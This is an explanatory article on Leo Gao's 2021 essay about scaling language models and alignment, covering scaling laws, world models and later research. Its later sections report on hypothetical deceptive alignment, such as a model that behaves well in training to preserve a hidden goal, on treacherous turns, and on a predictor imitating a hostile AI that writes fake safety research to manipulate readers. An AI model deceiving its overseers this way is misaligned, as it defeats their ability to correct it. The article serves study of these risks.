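# Leo Gao's 2021 essay on scaling language models and AI alignment

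## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

*Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021) is an essay by Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the research collective EleutherAI. Gao posted it on 2 June 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members had long been interested in the risks of AI. A moderator also added it to the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The essay is about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Gao considers what would happen if these models kept improving as developers made them larger, and how alignment researchers might use the improved models.

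The members of EleutherAI were training such models themselves, and Gao thought they had built up "tacit knowledge and intuitions" about scaling that other people in alignment might lack. He wanted to share these and suggest some topics for research. In a note at the top of the post, he described it as slightly rambling and mostly personal opinion that experiments would probably prove wrong within a year. He also stressed that he spoke for himself and not for the group, but in a retrospective published that July, EleutherAI (2021) called the essay "our first contribution to the wider alignment community".

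### GPT-3 and EleutherAI

The essay was responding to GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which was ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a written instruction and a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with several, which matched or beat specially trained systems that also had to answer from memory. It still did badly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

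GPT-3 was trained in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, but with a larger model, more text and more computation. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size. Some observers thought this was the most important result. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that Gao cites, the writer Gwern Branwen admitted he had expected the returns from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. Because they had not, he concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be both affordable and worth building. Before GPT-3 changed his mind, he wrote, he had never found the theoretical case for this kind of training convincing, since it might have needed more text or larger models than anyone could supply.

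OpenAI did not release GPT-3 itself. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Its members worked in public, and Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI*, a paper Gao co-wrote, that anyone in the world could observe and contribute at every stage. The group put together a large training dataset, the Pile, at the end of 2020. In March 2021 it released two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and in June it released GPT-J, with 6 billion. It had code that could train a model of GPT-3's full size, but ran into a worldwide shortage of the necessary chips. When Gao wrote the essay, he therefore had practical experience with models much smaller than the ones he was speculating about.

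EleutherAI defended its work on safety grounds. *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which Gao's essay links to, argued that important safety research needs direct access to large models, and that the first AI to transform society might well be a scaled-up version of the existing design. It said this was the time to study models of GPT-3's size, because they had been shown not to be catastrophic. The group would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. It also thought that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 had come from the publication of the paper, which showed everyone how simple the method was. Gao applied the same reasoning to his own essay. He had wondered whether writing about scaling might encourage more of it, but decided that one more post would make no real difference when half a dozen organisations were already racing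 to build larger models.

Gao later turned to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. He led the project reported in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025).

### Loss, and why it falls

The essay relies on a regularity in language models' loss that OpenAI's researchers had found a few months before GPT-3. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and a token given 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and measure loss in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Training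 adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over billions of tokens.

Suppose a text records only the tosses of a bent coin that lands heads three times out of four. A model that gives heads and tails equal chances has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model that gives heads its true probability of 3/4 has a loss of about 0.42 bits on each head and 2 bits on each tail, which averages 0.81 bits per toss. Raising the probability of heads to 90% increases the average to 0.94 bits, because the loss on each tail is much larger. The 0.81 bits are the irreducible loss of this text, which no model can get below because it comes from the randomness of the coin. Ordinary prose has an irreducible loss too, since a writer could nearly always have chosen another word, but nobody knows exactly how large it is.

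Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on the resources that go into training. They trained many models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss turned out to follow a power law in each of three things: the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computing power, or compute. When data is plentiful and the model has the best size for the budget, the law for compute is

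L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss in nats per token and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The exponent is what matters. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so a loss of 2 nats would fall to 1.78, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 1.59. To halve the loss takes about a million times the compute. (A cruder fit, to runs that did not use compute as efficiently, gave an exponent of 0.057 and a factor of 0.88; Kaplan and colleagues recommended 0.050 for predictions.)

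These returns are poor by most standards, but they were dependable. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of bending, and developers could use it to decide how to spend their money. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about five times larger and the data only about twice as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to that advice. The broader pattern continued after GPT-3. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an OpenAI plot in which one measure of performance follows a steady trend over a ten-billion-fold increase in compute, ending with GPT-4.

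However, the formula cannot hold indefinitely. As C grows without limit, L goes to zero, which would mean the model could predict every next word with certainty. Language has some randomness in it, so the trend must level off, as Gao notes in the essay and Kaplan and colleagues had noted before him.

They found a second problem, which let them guess where the levelling might start. Under their recipe the data grows slowly, and a model short of data improves more slowly than the compute law predicts. The two lines, if extended, cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The law must fail by that point, and Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss itself. They warned that the figures for compute, size and data could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. At their ratio of 4.3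 characters to a token, 1.7 nats is about 0.57 bits per character. That is just below the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated for English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter, according to a passage that Branwen quotes.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues thought the crossing point was still many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 appeared four months later. Its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by the figure Branwen gives, about a third of the compute needed to reach that point. Anyone who took the estimate at face value in 2021 had reason to wonder whether models that reached the floor would be very capable or merely very fluent. They could not tell from the loss curve, because a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, as Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned.

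### An agent built from a text predictor

Gao had already given one answer in a blog post on 17 August 2020, *Building AGI Using Language Models*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with something like the full range of human abilities. Gao wrote that GPT-3 was not AGI because it had no memory of past interactions and could not pursue a goal. But it differed in an important way from a chess program, which only needs to know about chess, because GPT-3 worked with text, which is about everything.

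Gao's argument was about what a language model must learn to lower its loss. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every sentence, so a model gains most by getting them right first. Once they are nearly perfect, the loss can fall further only if the model gets better at logic, at human behaviour and at how events tend to unfold. In Gao's illustration, which was not based on measurements, crude word statistics close half the gap between the loss of random text and the irreducible loss. Grammar closes half of what remains, and staying on topic and logical consistency each halve it again. Only a sixteenth of the gap is then left, and all the most abstract kinds of understanding lie within it. He concluded that a better language model must also have a better world model, an internal representation of the things and processes that text is about.

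A world model does not act, so Gao sketched what else a system would need in order to act. His example of a goal was to own as many paperclips as possible. The system keeps a written summary of its situation and prompts the language model to list possible actions. For each action, it prompts the model to predict what would happen next and how many paperclips the system would have at the end. Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in game-playing programs, repeats these prompts along many hypothetical sequences of actions and combines the answers into a score for each possible first action. The system takes the action with the highest score. That action may be as vague as finding the cheapest way to buy paperclips, in which case the language model breaks it down into smaller steps and finally into computer code or keystrokes. Other components turn screenshots and web pages into text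 to keep the summary up to date.

In this design, the system's builder sets the goal of making paperclips and uses the language model only to predict what would happen.

Gao called his scheme more a thought experiment than a plan. GPT-3 was not good enough at modelling the world, and he thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would do better. He expected that someone would most likely build a model whose loss came close to the irreducible level, and he took this to be the lesson of GPT-3. But he wrote that "nobody knows" how close the loss would have to come before the scheme worked.

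### The 2021 argument and its reception

The later essay keeps the premise about world models but turns from building an agent to alignment. Gao argues that text is so entangled with the rest of the world that a perfect predictor of it would have to model whatever produced it, including the people who wrote it, at least in as much detail as the text reveals. Real models are far from perfect, but Gao takes the scaling laws as evidence that larger ones will come closer. They might stall before they learn to reason well, or they might learn to after only a few more orders of magnitude of growth, with little warning. If they do, Gao thinks the first AI to transform society could be a language model, and its knowledge of people might help with alignment. Researchers could try to extract a representation of human values from it, have it imitate human thinkers, use it to extend human judgement,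 or ask it questions. Gao had modest hopes for these ideas and saw them mainly as ways to get help with the harder problem of aligning much more powerful systems.

The essay drew a small, friendly response. Its LessWrong page shows a score of 82 and eleven comments, of which one is a moderator's notice about the Alignment Forum and nine belong to a thread about Mary's Room. This thought experiment asks whether a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour, but has never seen any, learns something new when she first sees red. A reader called Dustin had been discussing it with his 11-year-old daughter, who decided that language is bad at conveying mental states. Her view was in tension with Gao's praise of language as a medium. Gao replied that if words cannot convey some private quality of experience, a system that models people from the outside can do without it, because it makes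 no difference to prediction. Another reader, Victor Levoso, objected that Mary would notice having learned something and might say so, which a text predictor would need to get right. The thread then turned into an argument over whether the thought experiment proves anything. Four later LessWrong posts link to the essay, including a list of key papers on language model safety, which is respectable for a blog post but not evidence of wide influence.

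The one remaining comment, from Charlie Steiner, was about alignment. He liked the essay and asked whether a language model would be safe to use inside an optimization process, for instance to judge which actions are good. He feared a result like the pictures from DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerated whatever an image-recognition network detected until dogs' faces covered the picture. The paperclip agent of 2020 shows why this is a serious worry. A search that always takes the highest-scoring move will tend to find moves that the model has overrated, and it will find more of them the longer it searches.

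## Why would predicting text require a model of the world, and would scaling produce one?

Gao used Wikipedia to show that programs can produce identical text in very different ways. One program might store only correlations between words. Another might represent the things the articles describe, such as sunsets, Canadian geese and cups of coffee, along with the people who see them, think about them and write their thoughts down. A third might simulate every particle on Earth, including those that make up the geese and Wikipedia's editors. If Wikipedia were the only text to predict, Gao thought, correlations between words would be easiest to learn, because people are very complicated and simulating a planet is far more than the task requires.

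### Resolution

More varied data makes modeling the world a more efficient way to predict text than storing correlations between words. Gao used "resolution" to mean how far a dataset narrows down the possible states of the world. Many possible worlds could have produced the same Wikipedia, but fewer could have produced both the same Wikipedia and the same tweets. A program that has only correlations between words must learn tweets from scratch, apart from some grammar, while one that represents people and the things they write about can reuse most of what it already has.

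As an invented example, suppose that word patterns take up 10 units of a network's capacity for every body of text, or corpus, while a shared model of people and things takes 25 units once and 2 more per corpus. For one corpus, word patterns need 10 units and the shared model needs 27. For three, they need 30 and 31. From the fourth corpus on, the shared model needs less capacity, at 33 units against 40, and for ten it needs less than half as much. A particle simulation that took a million units once and nothing afterwards would eventually need the least capacity, but only after about half a million corpora. Gao did not expect this to happen in practice, since even the most detailed data anyone could collect would fall far short of what it would require.

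Text in other languages has a similar effect to tweets, because it describes much the same world in different words. Video narrows the possible models further. If the data records only whether a coin landed heads or tails, a random number generator is the most efficient model of it, but a program that has to predict a high-definition video of the toss may do better to simulate the coin. Gao also suggested adding artificial data, such as text in simple ciphers or computer-generated proofs, chosen so that the process behind the data would be much easier to model than the text itself. He noted that human writing leaves out a lot, so a model might learn what people think about a physical phenomenon without learning how it works. He proposed to fix this, if necessary, with data that people had not written.

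The argument assumes that training will find the simplest description of all the data and not get stuck on one that is easier to reach. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses arithmetic to suggest how this might happen. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so it memorises first. But text from the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, and after enough of them the general method becomes the simplest way to predict the answers.

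Gao thought that even when two models output the same text, the kind of representation behind it mattered a great deal for safety. Some of his ideas for alignment depended on finding human concepts inside the model. A model of word patterns might not contain any, though it would be just as useful to someone building a powerful system. It would also be right for the wrong reasons, and so more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Making the model larger could hide this defect, because more of the questions people thought to ask would resemble its training data. It would then fail when the world changed, perhaps because of an AI built from it. A model with human concepts could also fail in new situations, but Gao expected its failures to be easier to predict.

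### Why grammar comes before reasoning

Even if a world model is the best way to predict varied text, training may take a long time to produce one. Gao had written in 2020 that a model gains most by getting the common patterns right first. He called these easy patterns low-order correlations, and the ones that need facts or reasoning high-order correlations. Suppose better grammar saves 0.5 bits on every token, while better reasoning saves 5 bits on one token in 1,000. Over 1,000 tokens, grammar saves 500 bits and reasoning saves 5. Gao pointed out that a fluent paragraph of falsehoods has a much lower loss than a true paragraph with broken grammar.

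Branwen had described the same order of learning, with rough figures. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and from there each improvement is smaller and harder to get. One of his examples is a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream. A model that cannot tell whether the next pronoun should be "he" or "she" loses 1 bit by guessing, but the sentence has about 70 characters, so the average loss rises by less than 0.02 bits. Forgetting ten sentences later whether somebody is alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits, and thought the last few tenths of a bit required most of what we call intelligence.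 In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, he still held that such models memorise a huge number of facts before reasoning becomes "worthwhile" to learn.

### The weak and strong scenarios

Loss cannot fall to zero, so the scaling law must stop holding at some point, and Gao described two ways this might happen. In his weak capabilities scenario, loss drifts above the predicted curve and either settles above the irreducible level or approaches it so slowly that further scaling is impractical. A model might use up its capacity memorizing the name of every town on Earth, or reproducing human typing errors exactly, before it learned logic. Humans might also be too hard to model, or the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, might be unable to learn high-order reasoning at all. Language models would keep improving but would never become capable or dangerous enough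 to need aligning.

In the strong capabilities scenario, loss follows the curve down to the irreducible level, or gets close enough at a reasonable cost. By then the model has learned the process that produces text, including the people who write it, in as much detail as text reveals. Gao thought there was a fairly good chance of this after only a few more orders of magnitude of growth, because people who had bet that neural networks could never do a particular thing had usually lost. He was also struck by the finding that larger models learn more from each example, when he would have expected them to need more data.

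Gao was most worried about when reasoning would improve. It might improve slowly for a long time while the model learned trivia, then quickly once the trivia ran out. The loss curve would probably show nothing unusual, even though results on tests of the model's abilities would change a great deal. He wrote that people were already misjudging GPT-3, because some took its perfect grammar for superintelligence and others noticed that it reasoned like a three-year-old.

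Learning easy patterns before reasoning does not by itself imply a sudden jump in reasoning. Easy patterns become scarce gradually, and reasoning consists of many skills, some useful far more often than others. Models might learn these skills one at a time over several generations, in which case reasoning would improve steadily.

### Best-of-n and a better objective

Gao also suspected that a different training objective could produce reasoning much sooner. His evidence was that GPT-3's output became far more coherent when someone generated several samples and kept the best. Choosing the best of n samples applies roughly log₂ n bits of optimization, so choosing the best of 8 applies about 3 bits. To write something that good on the first attempt, a model would have to make it about eight times as probable, which would lower the loss on the passage by about 3 bits. For a 100-token passage,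 that is only 0.03 bits per token, compared with a total loss of two or three bits per token.

Ordinary training cannot target those particular 0.03 bits, and a model could get the same reduction by memorising trivia. A small change to the objective, giving extra weight to logical coherence, might therefore achieve a lot. Nobody had made this work, though Gao thought people had tried. If somebody succeeded, highly intelligent models would arrive sooner. They might also have richer internal representations, which would help with alignment, but he did not think this would make up for the faster progress.

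### Experiments on world models

Gao admitted in 2021 that he had little experimental evidence about what language models represent internally. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, without the board or the rules. Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on the full range of games.

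Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, they altered its internal activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, while the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when checked against that board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

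Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a much less encouraging result with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (its R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's physics, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between the bodies. Its predictions were poor, and when Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fit them, they found a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model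 that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This shows that nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee a correct model of the underlying process. It is weaker evidence against Gao's claim, which was about varied data. The planet model only had to predict positions, which the astronomer Johannes Kepler could do from the shapes of orbits without any theory of force. By the resolution argument itself, we should expect shortcuts when there is only one kind of data.

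Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the right set of legal moves. They then gave models small new tasks based on the board and measured how consistently each model treated different games that had reached the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1, while an untrained one scored 0.708. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, since a network may use a representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when it learns something else. But Gao wanted world models partly because he hoped they would hold up in new situations, and the Othello models did badly on these new tasks.

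Some of the best evidence about language models trained on much broader data comes from work on several languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Gao had hoped that multilingual text would encourage this kind of sharing.

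The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a feature for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. So it was combining two facts about the world rather than repeating a memorised answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The results show that some human-level concepts exist in the model and affect its output, but not how much of its behaviour still rests on word patterns.

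### How the forecast turned out

The strong scenario came much closer to what happened than the weak one. Language models clearly did not stall before they became capable enough to need aligning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder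 to measure.

Gao's warning about timing has held up less well. He was right that a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to particular skills. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) makes the same point, contrasting predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities. But METR's trend is a fast, fairly regular rise that anyone could follow, not a long plateau with a jump at the end. The trend does not quite test his prediction, because developers did not rely on larger models and next-token prediction alone. They also found an objective rather like the one he had imagined.

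That objective is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and answer to a problem, for example in mathematics or programming. A program scores the attempt 1 if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, credit this method with the large improvement in reasoning in systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The method resembles picking the best of several samples, except that the model learns from the choice and needs fewer attempts next time.

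Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training to see whether it teaches new reasoning or brings out what a model can already do. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses did not seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

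This fits Gao's intuition about samples fairly well. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts needs about 8 bits of selection to solve it reliably. Reinforcement learning can supply some of those bits, but in one comparison of training methods it did not supply them all. The trained models' success rate on a single attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the original model's rate when given 256 attempts.

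Reinforcement learning only partly matches the objective he imagined, though. It is an extra stage after ordinary training on text, and the reward depends on the final answer, so a model can be rewarded despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that a model could gain new abilities by training on a stronger model's written reasoning. This is closer to ordinary text prediction, but many of the next words in such text depend on logic, so it changes the data more than the objective.

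Their conclusion that reinforcement learning stays within the original model's abilities may not hold. They studied models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can exceed the original model's abilities if it uses a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

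The method also needs a way to check answers. According to Newsroom America, developers have found it harder to apply when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

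## Would such a model have goals of its own, or only imitate those who do?

Gao did not raise this question in his 2021 essay. He treated a language model as something people would prompt, question or search for human concepts. Similarly, the builder of his 2020 agent supplied the goal and used the model only for predictions. He mentioned inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training was meant to give it, only as a problem in human brains. He mentioned deception once, when he described a proposed AI that would answer only scientific questions. The hope was that it would never understand people well enough to deceive us, but Gao did not explain why it might try to.

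### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already described how a trained model might acquire a goal that nobody gave it. In the paper, an optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, because it searches through a network's possible parameters for ones that give a low loss. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

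One example is an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. In a real case, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people pursue food, company and much else, and some decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimizers were more likely when a task was varied, and used a simple model to explain why. They measured optimization in bits, each of which halves the range of remaining possibilities. Suppose that training can apply P bits and that the network will face N situations, each needing a different response. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

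(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000, and building a search uses 500 of that but adds 10 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 60 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and 15 with it, so building the search is now the better choice. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model rests on questionable simplifications.

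By this argument, a network trained on the whole internet is a good candidate for developing a mesa-optimizer. They also expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely in larger networks, in networks under pressure to find compact solutions, and in tasks that involve modelling people. People pursue goals, so a network that predicts them may need to represent the pursuit of goals, and it could use the same machinery to pursue goals of its own. This list closely matches what Gao recommended or expected. He wanted large models, varied data and detailed models of people because he thought they would produce human concepts, but they might also produce a mesa-optimizer.

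There are also reasons to doubt that such a model would learn to search. Search takes time, and a network like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Hubinger and colleagues expected such limits to favour ready-made rules over search. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around these limits, however, because it can use its own text as memory. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

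Even if a predictor does search, the goal of that search may not be its own. A network that predicts chess games might look for strong moves when the player is a grandmaster, but it should predict blunders when the player is a beginner. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, still thought that any competent predictor would be a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". To predict tomorrow's posts on the Alignment Forum, it could not model the entire world in detail and would have to choose what to concentrate on. Managing its own effort is very different from wanting something to happen in the world. But they worried that a predictor might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions.

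### The exchange under Alignment Newsletter 156

In the summer of 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that a future GPT need not be "trying" to predict the next word. He made the argument in the comments on issue 156 of his Alignment Newsletter, which had summarised Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The choice of training objective contains perhaps tens of bits of information and the dataset contains millions, so he expected the data to determine most of the model's properties. Developers could have trained it to fill in missing words instead and ended up with roughly the same model, so it would make little sense to say that the model was trying to do whichever task they chose. Someone who thought it was trying to predict the next word would expect it to persuade people to become more predictable, but Shah thought it probably would not.

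A reader objected that some objectives might make an aligned model much more likely than others would. Shah agreed that his argument had not ruled this out, but he still believed the choice of objective hardly mattered.

Another commenter drew the more worrying conclusion that if we cannot infer a model's goal from its training objective, we do not know what its goal is or whether it has one. Most goals it might have, the commenter added, would lead to a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop. Shah replied that this seemed reasonable to him and was compatible with what he had written. Shah's original argument gives a reason to doubt that the model pursues accurate prediction at any cost, but it does not show that the model has no goals.

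### Simulators

Gao's essay contains much of another answer. To explain why predicting text requires a world model, he quoted a post on prompt programming that grew out of Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). The paper argued that the examples in a GPT-3 prompt often help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it the task. If a prompt can locate a task, it can presumably locate a person too, and Gao suggested having a model emulate Einstein, a group of people or a nonhuman agent. He also noticed that GPT-3 tends to answer as a typical internet user would, and wanted research on how to get its best guess instead.

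Gao did not clearly separate the model from the people it imitates. He thought the safety of an emulated human would depend on how well aligned humans are and how accurate the emulation is. Those are good questions about the emulated human, but they leave out the network that produces the emulation.

In *Simulators* (2022), a researcher known as janus made the separation explicit, after getting comments on a draft from Gao and others. janus called GPT a simulator and the characters and events in its text simulacra, and compared the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who gets an exam question right and one who gets it wrong, so we attribute the error to the student rather than to physics. Likewise, GPT can write a villain's plans and then the mistake that ruins them, without wanting either to succeed. The general claim, which janus called the prediction orthogonality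 thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own abilities.

*Simulators* also argues that GPT would not want to predict text well. An agent with that goal would steer conversations towards predictable subjects, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. But next-token training uses existing text and scores each prediction separately. The network never continues from its own output during this training, so training does not reward it for making later text easier to predict. Branwen had said that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles, but janus saw no evidence of an actor behind the roles.

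This is a good account of what the training rewards, but a mesa-optimizer is by definition a model that training has given a goal nobody specified. janus accepted this, saying that the description applies to GPT only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", and left open whether a predictive model might have goals other than prediction.

### Imitating a dangerous AI

A predictor with no goals could still be dangerous if it imitated something that had them. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote an article that it attributed, at the end, to an AI writer. The version they used had some training beyond text prediction, which may have influenced the result, but they expected the problem to grow because a predictor has more reason to attribute excellent work to AI systems as those systems improve. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played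 by humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022.

Suppose someone prompts a predictor with the title page of a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. Suppose also, for illustration, that the predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers will produce such a document by then, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence will exist, and a 1 in 2 chance that such a system would publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. The fake is then five times as likely as the real one. A good predictor would usually write what it predicts the hostile AI would write, even if its training data contained no such text and it has no goal of harming its users.

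A model could do harm even if it imitated a hostile superintelligence imperfectly. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to act like one, and whose advice nobody should take. Their main remedy is to prompt the model for the work of humans in a world without advanced AI. This becomes harder as the request becomes more ambitious, because humans are less likely to have produced the result. Without such a remedy, they warn, the method would be safe only if misaligned AI was unlikely to appear anyway. Gao had not considered this danger. It is greatest for the kind of request he most wanted to make, which was for help aligning systems much more powerful than the model.

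### Deceptive alignment

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a mesa-optimizer that behaves well during training in order to keep its own goal. They called this deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a robot that is supposed to go to corner A of a grid but has the goal of reaching corner B. It will make five trips, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three. This strategy makes sense only for a system whose goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters. The system must also represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and predict that the threat of modification will end.

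By March 2022, Gao's main concern within inner alignment was deceptive mesa-optimizers. He considered other misaligned mesa-optimizers an easier case because at least they would not try to hide. EleutherAI also had a project on where mesa-optimization appears and when it can lead to deception.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues thought deceptive alignment was less likely in a pure predictor than in most other systems. A goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated to specify, so training might instead produce a model that has a simpler goal and pretends to have the intended one. Prediction is already a simple goal for a network that has a good model of the world, so substituting another goal would simplify the network much less. Next-token training also doesn't directly reward long-term goals, and knowing about its own situation improves a model's predictions only slightly.

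But people have long-term goals, and a network that predicts people must be able to represent those goals. Further training might put this ability to another use. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues were especially concerned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers. This training might simply select a helpful character for the model to predict. It might instead remove most of the simulation and keep the part of the character that pursues goals, which would turn the network into an agent. They considered the harmless outcome plausible but uncertain, and thought it would be very hard to tell which had happened.

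### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Anthropic researchers who found shared concepts across languages in 2025 also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it a line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the next line, the word "rabbit" was active inside the network as a possible ending, and the model wrote a line that led up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

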